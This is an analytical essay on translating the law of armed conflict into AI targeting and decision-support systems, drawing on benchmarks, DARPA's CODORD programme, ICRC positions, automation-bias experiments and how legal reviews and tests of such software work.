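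How the question is asked can matter even more. On the hard baggage questions in *DeonticBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 6 per cent of the time when asked for the fee directly, and 86 per cent of the time when shown worked examples and asked to write a program. The airline's rules and the passengers' facts were the same in both cases.

Neither result comes from rewording a question, but *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. The researchers rewrote statements about contracts, tax law and clinical trials to include negations, conditions and exceptions. In a pilot, newer models given basic instructions had judged 90 to 95 per cent of the original statements correctly. On the rewritten contract statements, no model scored above 70.2 per cent. Some rewritten versions, such as those with double negatives, kept the original meaning, but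 many changed it. The researchers also checked that the new versions were harder, so the drop overstates the effect of wording alone.

A military could isolate that effect by describing the same strike in several ways. It could write that the attack is expected to kill 4 of the 100 residents in one version and that 96 are expected to survive in another, or call the target a "compound" in one and a "group of houses" in another. Lawyers would first confirm that the versions were legally equivalent, so any change in the verdict between them would count as an error.

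### Why good reasons may not explain the answer

A language model can write a fluent paragraph citing Article 57 to argue that a strike is lawful, or another to argue that it is unlawful. It produces text that plausibly follows from the text so far, so a justification written after the verdict "lawful" will usually defend that verdict. Suppose a model tends to approve strikes whenever the request calls the target "hostile". It might justify its verdict by the value of the enemy headquarters and the time of day, without mentioning that word. An officer could agree with every sentence and still not know what had produced the verdict. To find out, a tester would have to remove "hostile" from the request and see whether the verdict changed.

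Nananukul and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step in ordinary language, 41 per cent of the cases examined combined sound reasoning with a wrong answer. In 39 per cent, both were right. Two methods had disagreed on these cases, so they were probably harder than average. A language model also judged whether the reasoning was sound. Still, the results show why a lawyer who approves a model's reasoning can't assume that its conclusion follows.

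Reasoning before answering can also change a model's answer. In *WARBENCH*, it raised five models' compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest prompting a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This could help the model identify a hospital, for example, but listing the hospital would not prove that it had influenced the plan.

### CODORD

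The steps a logic program takes to reach an answer are also the explanation for it. This is the main attraction of having a language model translate the law into a logic program instead of applying the law itself. In 2024, DARPA announced Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD), a programme to develop such translation. Deontic reasoning deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. DARPA hopes the programme will help autonomous systems apply rules of engagement and preserve a commander's intent as orders pass down the chain of command.

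The programme addresses the difficulty of writing logical rules by hand, which also slowed the expert systems of the 1980s. Grosof (2024), who managed the programme, estimates in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)* that writing and debugging one logical statement by hand costs between $100 and $10,000 and takes days to months. Grosof wants to use language models for translation but not for reasoning.

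DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, the call for proposals, sets out the process:

1. A person enters a sentence or short passage in English.
2. The software turns it into one or a few logical statements.
3. People review, test and correct the result, by editing the logic or by changing the English and running the translation again.
4. A reasoning engine uses the corrected statements to answer questions, with a proof for each answer.

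The logic has to handle exceptions and the separate beliefs, intentions and duties of several people. Its proofs must make sense to people with no training in logic. DARPA's *Teaching AI What it Should and Shouldn't Do* (2024) describes a banking system that works this way. A compliance officer asks whether a transaction is allowed and gets an answer that cites the regulations. However, experts had to translate them by hand, which was slow.

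An independent team is meant to compare each contractor's method with manual translation in at least three areas of use.

| Measure | Target after one year | Target after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to test questions | At most three times as many as with manual translation | No more than with manual translation |
| Share of final logical statements that the software generated | 40% | 80% |
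| Total working time, including corrections | At most twice that of manual translation | No longer than manual translation |

If the manual version answers 1 per cent of the test questions wrongly, the first-year target allows the software to answer 3 per cent wrongly. These measures would not reveal a misreading that the software and the human translators shared. DARPA planned for work to begin in February 2025. Its programme page lists papers by the contractors but gives no results from the independent comparison.

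### One order in English and in logic

Grosof's presentation includes an example. In a revocable order, a Colonel Smith permits a Major Kinjay to air drop equipment packages if operation Blue Falcon gets the green light. Written more readably, the logical version is:

```
by default, Smith permits Kinjay to drop P at L
    if Blue Falcon is an assault operation with a green light
    and P is an equipment package
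    and L is in map sector 578306
```

The English sentence mentions neither an assault nor a map sector. Smith may have specified both elsewhere, perhaps on a map attached to the order, and a translator who knew this would be right to include them. But the logic would look just as precise if the software had invented the sector. Other choices are harder to spot because both readings fit the English.

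| Wording | One reading | Another reading | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if" the operation has a green light | It had one when the aircraft took off | It has one at the moment of the drop | Headquarters cancels the operation during the flight |
| Permission "if" | Drops without a green light need separate permission | Drops without a green light are forbidden | Another officer authorises a drop to a cut-off unit |
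| "Revocable" | Only Smith can revoke the order | Smith's superiors can revoke it too | A general countermands it |
| Permission for Kinjay | Kinjay must carry out the drop | Kinjay may assign it to a subordinate | Kinjay is ill |

An officer would settle most of these questions from context or by asking Smith, but the translator has to settle them in advance or leave them for someone to answer later. A good tool could show Smith the cancelled flight and ask whether the drop should go ahead, which is easier for him than checking the logic.

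The order is also much simpler than most of the law, since it mostly concerns named people, places and things. A model translating the legal phrase "effective advance warning" might add a definition, such as 30 minutes' notice, because that makes the program easier to run. The reviewer then has to notice that this definition is a legal decision rather than a translation.

### What the translators have achieved

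Raytheon's *RTX BBN Technologies to empower AI to understand and apply regulatory "legalese"* (2025) announced DONATELLO, a CODORD project meant to translate complex regulations into executable logic with a person involved. BBN's partners include Johns Hopkins University, where Jurayj and colleagues did their tax study. They compared language models' direct answers with Prolog programs that the models wrote from the statute and the facts. They counted a case as unanswered if its program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds.

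| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prolog | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| OpenAI o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |

Translation reduced wrong answers for all three models and, for o3, also produced many more right ones. GPT-5 improved mostly by answering less often, since about 20 per cent of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with 24 per cent before. Accepting an answer only when GPT-5's direct calculation and its program agreed left 46 right, 6 wrong and 48 unanswered. A headquarters with a lawyer on duty and an hour to spare might accept that many unanswered questions in exchange for fewer errors, but a patrol under fire probably couldn't.

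The tax sections had also been edited to make them unambiguous, so the models were translating a text that lacked much of what makes the law of armed conflict difficult. Even so, *DeonticBench* reports that the best score on its hardest tax calculations was 44.4 per cent, and that many of the mistakes came from programs that ran normally but gave the wrong answer. Such a program can apply a rule without any logical error when the rule differs from the one the legislature wrote.

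Errors that stop a program from running can also be dangerous, depending on what the software does next. In *LOGicalThought*, another CODORD project, a model writes the logic, the system discards any statements that fail to compile, and a reasoning engine runs the rest. The system then passes everything to a language model, which gives the final answer. *LOGicalThought* was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. But if a rule permits attacks on enemy military vehicles and only its exception for ambulances fails to compile, the remaining program permits an attack on an ambulance. The final model might catch the error, but the answer would then depend on the model's judgement again, not on a proof. Software for military use should stop when any part of a rule is missing.

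Jurayj and colleagues got much better results by giving the models a version of the tax law that people had already translated, along with five solved cases similar to the one in question. The models then had to translate only the facts. A military could do the same by having lawyers and logicians translate its rules of engagement once and check the translation carefully, leaving the model to describe each new incident. The description would still need checking, because the program, like Arkin's governor, could not correct a mistake such as recording a farmer with a rifle as a "fighter".

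## Can the legal judgement be left to people?

A military that doubts whether anyone can encode terms such as "excessive" or "fighter" can try to avoid encoding them. It can have software predict facts and leave lawyers to apply the law to them, or it can limit where, when and against what it uses a weapon, so that the hard legal questions seldom arise. In both cases, people make the legal judgement, often with a machine's output in front of them.

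### Lawyers before and after the algorithm

The law professor Ashley Deeks, in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), proposed a process in which lawyers work both before and after the algorithm. Her later summary, the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), uses the example of software that predicts whether a person is an imperative threat to security. Under Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying army may intern a civilian for imperative reasons of security. The process has three phases:

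1. Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant rules and the facts that matter most. In the example, these include hostile acts, age, past detentions, links to armed groups, former jobs, tribal ties and communications networks.
2. Programmers, working with lawyers and operators, train the algorithm on past cases that include those facts.
3. The algorithm makes a prediction and gives its level of confidence. Military lawyers then decide whether the person meets the legal test, and advise the commander.

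Deeks also suggests keeping the software narrow and having it show only high-confidence recommendations. She compares the software to the risk scores that some American judges consult before deciding on bail. She expects benefits even before the software makes a prediction, because officials would have to agree on which law applies and which facts count, and departments outside the defence ministry could take part.

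The process works best when the software predicts a fact, such as whether a man attended a meeting of an armed group. Predicting whether he is an "imperative threat to security" is almost applying the legal test. If the past cases are detention decisions, the software learns whom earlier officers detained, and the lawyer in the third phase reviews an imitation of their legal conclusions. A military would stay closer to Deeks's aim by having the software make several narrow predictions and leaving the lawyer to combine them.

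Even then, the lawyer has to know what went into each score. Suppose the software gives a man a 60 per cent chance of being a threat, or odds of 1.5 to 1, partly because the army has detained him before. The lawyer reads about that detention in his file, decides it triples the odds, and arrives at 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. She has counted the same fact twice. If the army was wrong to detain him the first time, that mistake has now helped to justify detaining him again.

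Deeks would keep lawyers in the process at least until war becomes too fast for people to follow ("hyperwar"). A lawyer usually has time to read a file in a detention case, but there may be only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

### Limits on place, time and target

The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that the duty of distinction governs how people use a weapon, not the weapon itself. On this view, if a torpedo cannot tell a warship from a ferry, the commander makes the distinction himself by firing it in waters without ferries.

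The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also relies heavily on such choices, but it wants some weapons banned outright. In its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks. It holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. The paper covers only autonomous weapon systems, not decision-support systems.

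In the ICRC's view, each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. That person must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make while it is active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. Nobody can do this unless the possible strikes are few, so the ICRC recommends a treaty that limits them.

| Proposed limit | Question it makes rarer | Case that can still arise |
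|---|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | Is this man surrendering? | The crew of a targeted tank climbs out with raised hands |
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships | Is someone using this lorry to carry troops? | A tank on a plinth |
| Only where there are no civilians | Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | A family flees into the area |
| A small area and a short time | Has the situation changed since activation? | The enemy abandons a position ten minutes later |
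| Few strikes | How much harm could one mistaken activation do? | The first strike hits the wrong vehicle |
| Supervision and a means of switching off | Should someone call off the attack? | The radio link fails |

Limiting the area and time a weapon searches can greatly reduce mistaken strikes, even when its software is no more accurate. Suppose civilian lorries that resemble rocket launchers appear at a rate of one per 20 square kilometres per hour, and the weapon mistakes one in 100 of them for a launcher. If it searches 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will make about one mistaken strike in every 2,000 missions. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it will make about three mistaken strikes in every ten missions.

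The ICRC says that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons within limits like these. They generally use them against missiles, radars or warships, often from a fixed position and away from civilians, and a person almost always supervises. Mines are the main exception. A mine that explodes when someone steps on it is a crude autonomous weapon. Most states decided that fences and time limits were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines.

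Wood's argument and the ICRC's position conflict most over weapons that target people. A commander can sometimes find a place without civilians, but not one where no enemy soldier will surrender or be wounded. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands, which a sensor might mistake for preparing to fire. A defender of such weapons could reply that the law does not ban artillery, which also kills soldiers who are trying to surrender out of sight, but a gunner chooses a particular place and time to shell. The ICRC does not say that every use of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would be unlawful. It finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which the risk would not be significant. That is a reason for a new ban, but it does not prove that existing law already bans these weapons.

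The limits also have a military drawback, because many battles take place in cities, where the ICRC's conditions would rule out most autonomous weapons. The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to supervise each strike. If another weapon would feasibly let someone intervene to spare civilians, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use it.

### Do people judge well enough?

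In his 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of these weapons expect too much of human judgement. He says they imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. Psychologists have found that people in danger do none of these things reliably. Fear, anger, exhaustion and group pressure distort their decisions. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will probably comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do.

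Heller is right that it is unfair to compare a real machine with an ideal soldier. But his conclusion is a forecast, and confirming it would require testing soldiers and machines on the same tasks. A lawyer deciding whether to intern someone works in very different conditions from a rifleman under fire. Heller's argument therefore counts more against relying on a soldier's split-second decision than against Deeks's third phase or choosing an empty stretch of sea.

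### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed for more than ten years how much human judgement to require, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a text for 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records how the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to a preparatory meeting. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and he said it also specifies how people exercise them.

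Negotiators had fought over those words. A CCW GGE (2025) draft from December called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The word "control" stayed in, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. Austria complained publicly that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

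States also disagree about what the remaining words require. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does little more than repeat existing law. A commander could read "control and human judgment" as requiring him to look at every target, or as letting him approve a type of target once before launch.

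The review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 left this dispute to further talks. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, to recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In August, the ICRC (2026) had asked that any treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, but states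 have not yet accepted either as a binding rule.

### Trust it or check it

Most military AI leaves the final decision to a person anyway, but this creates a problem. Sari and Evans analyse a fictional decision-support system and find that the commander needs good grounds for trusting its outputs. Without them, his staff must recheck the outputs, which takes up the time the system was meant to save.

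Suppose a headquarters has six analysts who each work ten hours a day, and verifying a target takes one analyst two hours. Together they can verify 30 targets a day. A new system nominates 100 a day. If the commander has no reason to trust the system, he can still attack only 30 targets a day, and he gains little except a longer list to choose from.

He might have the analysts verify a random sample of 20 nominations and, if all are sound, approve the other 80. But even if 12 of the 100 were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all 12 about one time in 17. Sampling works better over a longer period. If the analysts verify 20 nominations a day for a month and find no mistake in 600, the true error rate is probably below 0.5 per cent, at least while the enemy and the terrain stay the same. That is a good reason to trust the system in general, but it does not verify a particular target, and Article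 57 requires doing everything feasible to verify each one. If live video is available, someone still has to look at it, even after a month without mistakes, because it might show a school bus beside the target.

Partial review keeps more of the system's speed. At six minutes per nomination, the analysts could look at all 100 in ten hours and have time left to fully verify 25 of the most doubtful ones. How many errors they catch depends on what they look at. If ten nominations are wrong, analysts who examine fresh video might catch eight. Analysts who see only the image the system used, with a red box around the vehicle and a score of 0.93, might catch three, because whatever caused the software's error may mislead them too.

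Giving software narrower tasks is the best way out of the dilemma, because some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Software might search 500 hours of drone video for rocket launchers and return 40 clips of 30 seconds each, which an analyst can watch in 20 minutes. Nobody checks the rest of the footage, but a launcher the software overlooked is only a missed target. If the software was also searching for civilians, missing them could get them killed. A system that only warns ("a bus has entered the street") is safer for the same reason, as long as nobody assumes the street is empty when there is no warning.

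This does not help with a system that only reports "lawful target". To check that conclusion, an analyst has to identify the target, look for civilians and judge the military advantage, which is all the work the analyst would have done without the system.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Checking also works only if people are willing to disagree with the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries for a 2024 article, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and recorded whether people changed their answers.

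People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more trusting of AI, which is a reason to test officers after training to see whether it worked.

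Changing one's answer is sensible if the adviser is usually right, so a switch does not by itself prove over-reliance. Colin Holbrook and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024, by making the advice random. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which was which, and then heard a robot's opinion. Although the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, they reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

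In that experiment, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice. Militaries could use the same order as a safeguard by having analysts record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. The results suggest that this would not stop analysts from deferring to the software, but it would at least leave a record of when they did.

Neither experiment recruited soldiers, who have training and may face punishment for mistakes. Direct evidence about soldiers is more limited. McVay and colleagues' study of military medical personnel measured trust and delegation but did not measure whether participants caught wrong advice.

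A case from 2003 shows how training can encourage over-reliance. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, but a person made the final decision to fire. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were very broad, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed as well, so over-reliance was only one of the causes.

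### Recommendations and the reasonable commander

A decision-support system supplies part of the information used to judge whether a commander acted reasonably under the law. Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for that purpose because it reaches its output in a substantively different way from a person reasoning about the law. She thinks systems that only provide intelligence can also shape a commander's legal reasoning, because their errors, biases and opacity carry over into it.

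In *Designing for Reasonableness*, Klaudia Klonowska makes the related argument that a system's design influences what its users come to see as reasonable. Suppose the screen shows a strike as "recommended" in green, lets the officer approve it with one click, and requires a written explanation only if he refuses. Refusing becomes the unusual choice that he must defend, even though the law has not changed. If the system shows an estimate of four civilian deaths, he will probably start from four, even if he would have guessed ten on his own.

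An investigator may face the same influence afterwards. If the commander followed a recommendation that his army had approved, the investigator can easily call him reasonable. If he rejected it and the target later killed some of his soldiers, he has more to explain. This is partly justified when the system has a good record, since a commander who ignores a reliable warning about civilians should have to account for it. But when every headquarters uses the same software, comparing commanders will not reveal a fault in it, because they all received the same advice.

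## How is a translation tested, and what happens when the system or the law changes?

If every headquarters uses the same software, testers have to find its faults before anyone relies on it. They can test whether it recognises trucks by showing it pictures of known vehicles and counting the mistakes. Testing whether it recognises excessive harm also requires a correct answer for each case, but qualified people often disagree about what that answer is. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman and colleagues found such disagreement among people who had read the same scenarios. If the software permits a strike that half a panel of lawyers would forbid, testers cannot tell from the panel's split alone whether the software has made a mistake.

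### Testing without an agreed answer

The simplest test uses only clear cases, but it leaves out those in which a commander most needs advice. If lawyers write 500 scenarios and discard the 200 on which they disagree, software can score 99 per cent by getting 297 of the remaining 300 right, without being tested on any of the disputed ones. Clear cases are still worth running first, because software that approves a strike on a working hospital has failed, however well it does on other cases.

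Testers can instead keep the disputed cases and record how the panel split. Suppose ten lawyers judge 100 strikes, agree unanimously on 70 and split six to four on the other 30. Software that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen lawyer in 88 per cent of cases, and no software could be expected to do better. A supplier that reports 99 per cent has probably treated the majority's view as the correct answer. Testers can also use the splits to judge when the software should refer a case to a person. If the software confidently labels a strike lawful when the panel split six to four, testers can count that as a fault without deciding which side was right.

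Testing the software on pairs of scenarios requires less agreement among lawyers. The two scenarios differ in only one legally relevant fact. For example, a strike on a headquarters will probably kill four civilians in the first and twelve in the second. Lawyers who disagree about the limit on civilian deaths can still agree that the second strike is harder to justify, so software that permits it and forbids the first is wrong. The experts in Statman's study suit this kind of test because they responded well to relevant facts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 legal experts, also found that judgements about proportionality responded to the facts that ought to matter.

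Some changes to the facts of a test case should reverse the software's answer. If it permits an attack on a soldier aiming a rifle, it must forbid an attack on the same soldier after he drops the rifle and raises his hands. But software that permits a strike on a headquarters at both noon and midnight passes a test of whether its answers are consistent, even if both strikes are excessive. Testers may also struggle to change only one fact. Moving the strike from noon to midnight reduces the number of people in the offices, but may also make it harder to see who is there.

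Testers can also examine why a system gave an answer. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that a weapon may distinguish fighters from civilians very well in tests, but that without a sound technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". In a rule-based system, testers can read the chain of rules. With an image classifier, they can cover parts of the picture, as Shaya did with the radar images. A language model's written reasons may not explain its answer, so testers can remove a fact it cites, such as a nearby school, and see whether the answer changes.

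### What 300 successes prove

Even when everyone agrees on the answers, a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If software fails with probability p, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers can set this probability at 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

Under the statistical rule of three, if software passes 300 independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. A headquarters that uses it for 2,000 cases a year might still get up to 20 wrong answers. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the 1 per cent limit to about 1.6 per cent.

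| Tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 independent scenarios | 1% |
| 30,000 independent scenarios | 0.01% |
| 300 scenarios made by rewording 10 basic ones | Up to 26% |
| 6 scenarios about surrender, among the 300 | 39% for surrender |

The figure in the third row is so high because 300 versions of ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The limit also applies only to situations like those tested. If the scenarios all take place in daylight, even 30,000 successes provide little evidence about how the system would perform in a night attack.

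If engineers adjust the software until it passes a scenario it had failed, passing that scenario is no longer evidence of how the software will handle new cases. Testers therefore need scenarios that the engineers have not seen, and need to add new ones after each round of repairs.

### Legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, but reviewers can set conditions if only some uses would be prohibited. Buchan suggests limiting AI systems to defence or to stable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout their use.

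Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 known to carry out reviews. Others may do so in secret. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review weapons as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, American reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They also consider restrictions on its use. A classifier that wrongly flags one civilian in 20 could plausibly pass, because none of the three questions sets an acceptable error rate.

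Decision-support software may go unreviewed. Buchan argues that it counts as a means of warfare if it processes information used for targeting. His examples are Lavender, which Israel has used to mark suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which it has used to identify buildings and other structures to attack. He counts both even though people make the final decision. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such software might not need review there unless it is an integral part of a weapon.

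One legal review can cover a shell's whole service life, because a properly stored shell will be about as accurate in five years as it was on the test range. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, explain why a single review works badly for AI. Suppliers increasingly provide AI as a service and retrain it while the military is using it. Its performance can fall when conditions differ from the training data, and an enemy may have tampered with that data. The supplier may also withhold technical information that reviewers need, to protect its trade secrets. Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to specify the conditions for lawful use instead of giving a single yes or no. This is sensible, but those conditions may be wrong for the next version of the system.

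### When to review again

Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service, but Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations. Altering software that defends a military's own network so that it can attack an enemy's network would be a material change, while making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

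That distinction is harder to apply to machine-learning software, because nobody knows how much its behaviour has changed until someone tests it. Adding 200 pictures of one kind of lorry to the training data may also change how the software classifies other lorries. A military that adopted Buchan's reading would still have to test every version, but it could send lawyers only the versions whose use or behaviour had changed.

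In the Lieber Institute's article, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough imagine that the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and targeting software stops recognising them. Engineers might need to update the software within hours. Under army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and one central office has to conduct a new review. McKee and Colclough doubt that this office could keep up. They propose letting lawyers in the field do a first review, letting regional commands approve changes to systems that headquarters has already reviewed, and creating a board to fast-track urgent cases.

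Their second proposal could work well if headquarters defined the permitted changes in advance. Headquarters might prohibit adding a new type of target but allow adding new pictures of a known tank, provided that the updated software passed 3,000 tests on civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The tests should include a farm trailer with and without a load of tyres, since the software may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank. But Buchan warns that commanders and their lawyers in the field may lack the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who have it.

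A weapon that keeps learning in the field may no longer be the weapon that the lawyers approved. The safest solution is to switch off learning before deployment and treat each retrained copy as an update. A military could also let the weapon adapt within limits, for example by letting it adjust to dust but not change what it may attack. Weekly reviews in the field would leave up to a week in which it could act on something nobody had checked. That might be acceptable for software that filters radar noise, but hardly for software that fires a gun. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that experience with cyber weapons, which also change, can help determine when a learning system needs another review.

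A system that learns from its users may also adopt their mistakes. In the Asser Institute's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare* (2025), Klonowska describes a user who is unsure about a correct recommendation and marks it as flawed, which can spread the error through the system. For example, if tired guards dismissed genuine alarms at a gate, software trained on their responses would learn to raise fewer genuine alarms.

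International guidance covers these problems only in part. heise online's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* describes recommendations connected with the 2026 summit on responsible military AI (REAIM). They include assessing risks before deployment and documenting decisions so that investigators can later establish who was responsible. A pre-deployment assessment does not cover an update installed a month later, so the records should also identify the version in use.

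Changes in the law could also require new reviews. On Buchan's reading, a state that accepted binding limits on autonomous weapons, such as those under discussion in Geneva, would have to review its existing weapons against those limits, even if the weapons' software had not changed.

### Constant tinkering

Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), examines how militaries bring AI decision-support systems into use. She conducted 16 interviews between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners, and also made field observations. Her interviewees included the commander of Task Force 59, an American naval unit that experimented with AI, and a scientist at TNO.

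Klonowska found that bringing in AI was slow and difficult, despite the promise of faster and better decisions. Training data rarely match the battlefield well, so developers keep modifying, retraining and fine-tuning the models, sometimes at the front. She calls this "techno-legal tinkering" because she thinks it changes legal norms along with the software. Expecting a better version soon can make people more willing to accept the current one's faults.

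Klonowska found that confidence scores often frustrated users, and that militaries experimented with setting thresholds in advance so that users would be less likely to reject the system. A threshold chosen for that purpose may be far from the level of certainty that the law requires. She also cautions that a score does not translate directly into the legal idea of doubt.

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam before she defended her thesis in March 2026, Klonowska said that militaries usually cannot test updated systems adequately and that a small change in the code can have large consequences. Her claim about testing is plausible because legal review is slow. If a lawyer needs five minutes to judge each answer, 300 tests take 25 hours, so one lawyer could not check a system that changed every night. Software can check clear cases much faster, but people must supply the answers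 for new or disputed ones.

The interviews are good evidence of how some practitioners work with AI and what troubles them, but most took place before the newest language models existed. They also cannot show how often an update makes a system worse. A military could measure that by testing every update on the same hidden scenarios as the previous version and publishing, or at least keeping, the results.

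### One new order, three systems

Suppose guards at a military base may fire on a vehicle that shows hostile intent, such as by accelerating at the gate. After a local ceasefire, headquarters orders them to fire only after a hostile act, such as shooting or breaking through the barrier. The base has software that shows a guard when its encoded orders permit him to fire. Before the software is updated, military lawyers review 300 test scenarios and mark 40 in which the answer should change. After the update, those 40 answers should be different and the other 260 should be the same.

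In a rule-based system, an engineer changes one condition:

```
before:  show "may fire" if hostile intent or hostile act
after:   show "may fire" if hostile act
```

The engineer must then check every other rule that uses either term. If he deletes "hostile intent" everywhere, he may also remove the rule that warns the guard about an accelerating car, which the guard now needs even more. The team also has to agree on what counts as a hostile act, including whether it covers a car that touches the barrier because its brakes failed. It can then run the 300 scenarios and trace any unexpected answer to a rule.

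A learned system may need much more work. Suppose the team trained it on 4,000 recorded approaches, of which labellers marked 600 as "hostile". Someone has to watch those 600 again and separate hostile acts from mere hostile intent. If only 150 show a hostile act, the team has far fewer examples for retraining. If the team keeps 30 of those for testing and the new version recognises them all, it might still miss about 10 per cent of hostile acts. The team must also recalibrate the scores and choose a new threshold. Raising the old threshold would not be enough, because a car racing towards the gate could score 0.99 before its driver did anything the new order counts as a hostile act.

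The change would have been much easier if labellers had recorded facts such as "accelerated", "fired" and "broke the barrier". The learned system could then have kept detecting those facts while a written rule applied the new order to them.

Someone can replace a sentence in a language model's instructions within a minute. But the model may still have access to an old manual that permits firing on hostile intent, or it may follow a pattern from its training. The team therefore has to remove or mark outdated copies of the order and run all 300 scenarios, several times each if the answers vary. It should add pairs of scenarios in which the same car stops at the barrier in one and breaks through it in the other. The team must also repeat the tests when the supplier replaces the model, even if the instructions stay the same.

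The new order only restricts when guards may use the gun, so it does not by itself make the gun a new weapon. But retraining the software to follow the order could change its behaviour enough to require another legal review. Even when an officer tightens the rules to protect civilians, retraining could introduce an error that the old version did not have.

### Does the code change the law?

The software can also influence the law. Vestner expects the use of AI to make several parts of targeting law more definite, including the treatment of doubt, direct participation in hostilities, excessive harm and feasible precautions. If an army sets the required certainty at 0.95, officers who see that figure every day may begin to treat it as the legal requirement, instructors may teach it, and allies may buy the same software. After ten years, an investigator might consider a commander who acted on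 0.9 unreasonable, even though no treaty contains either number.

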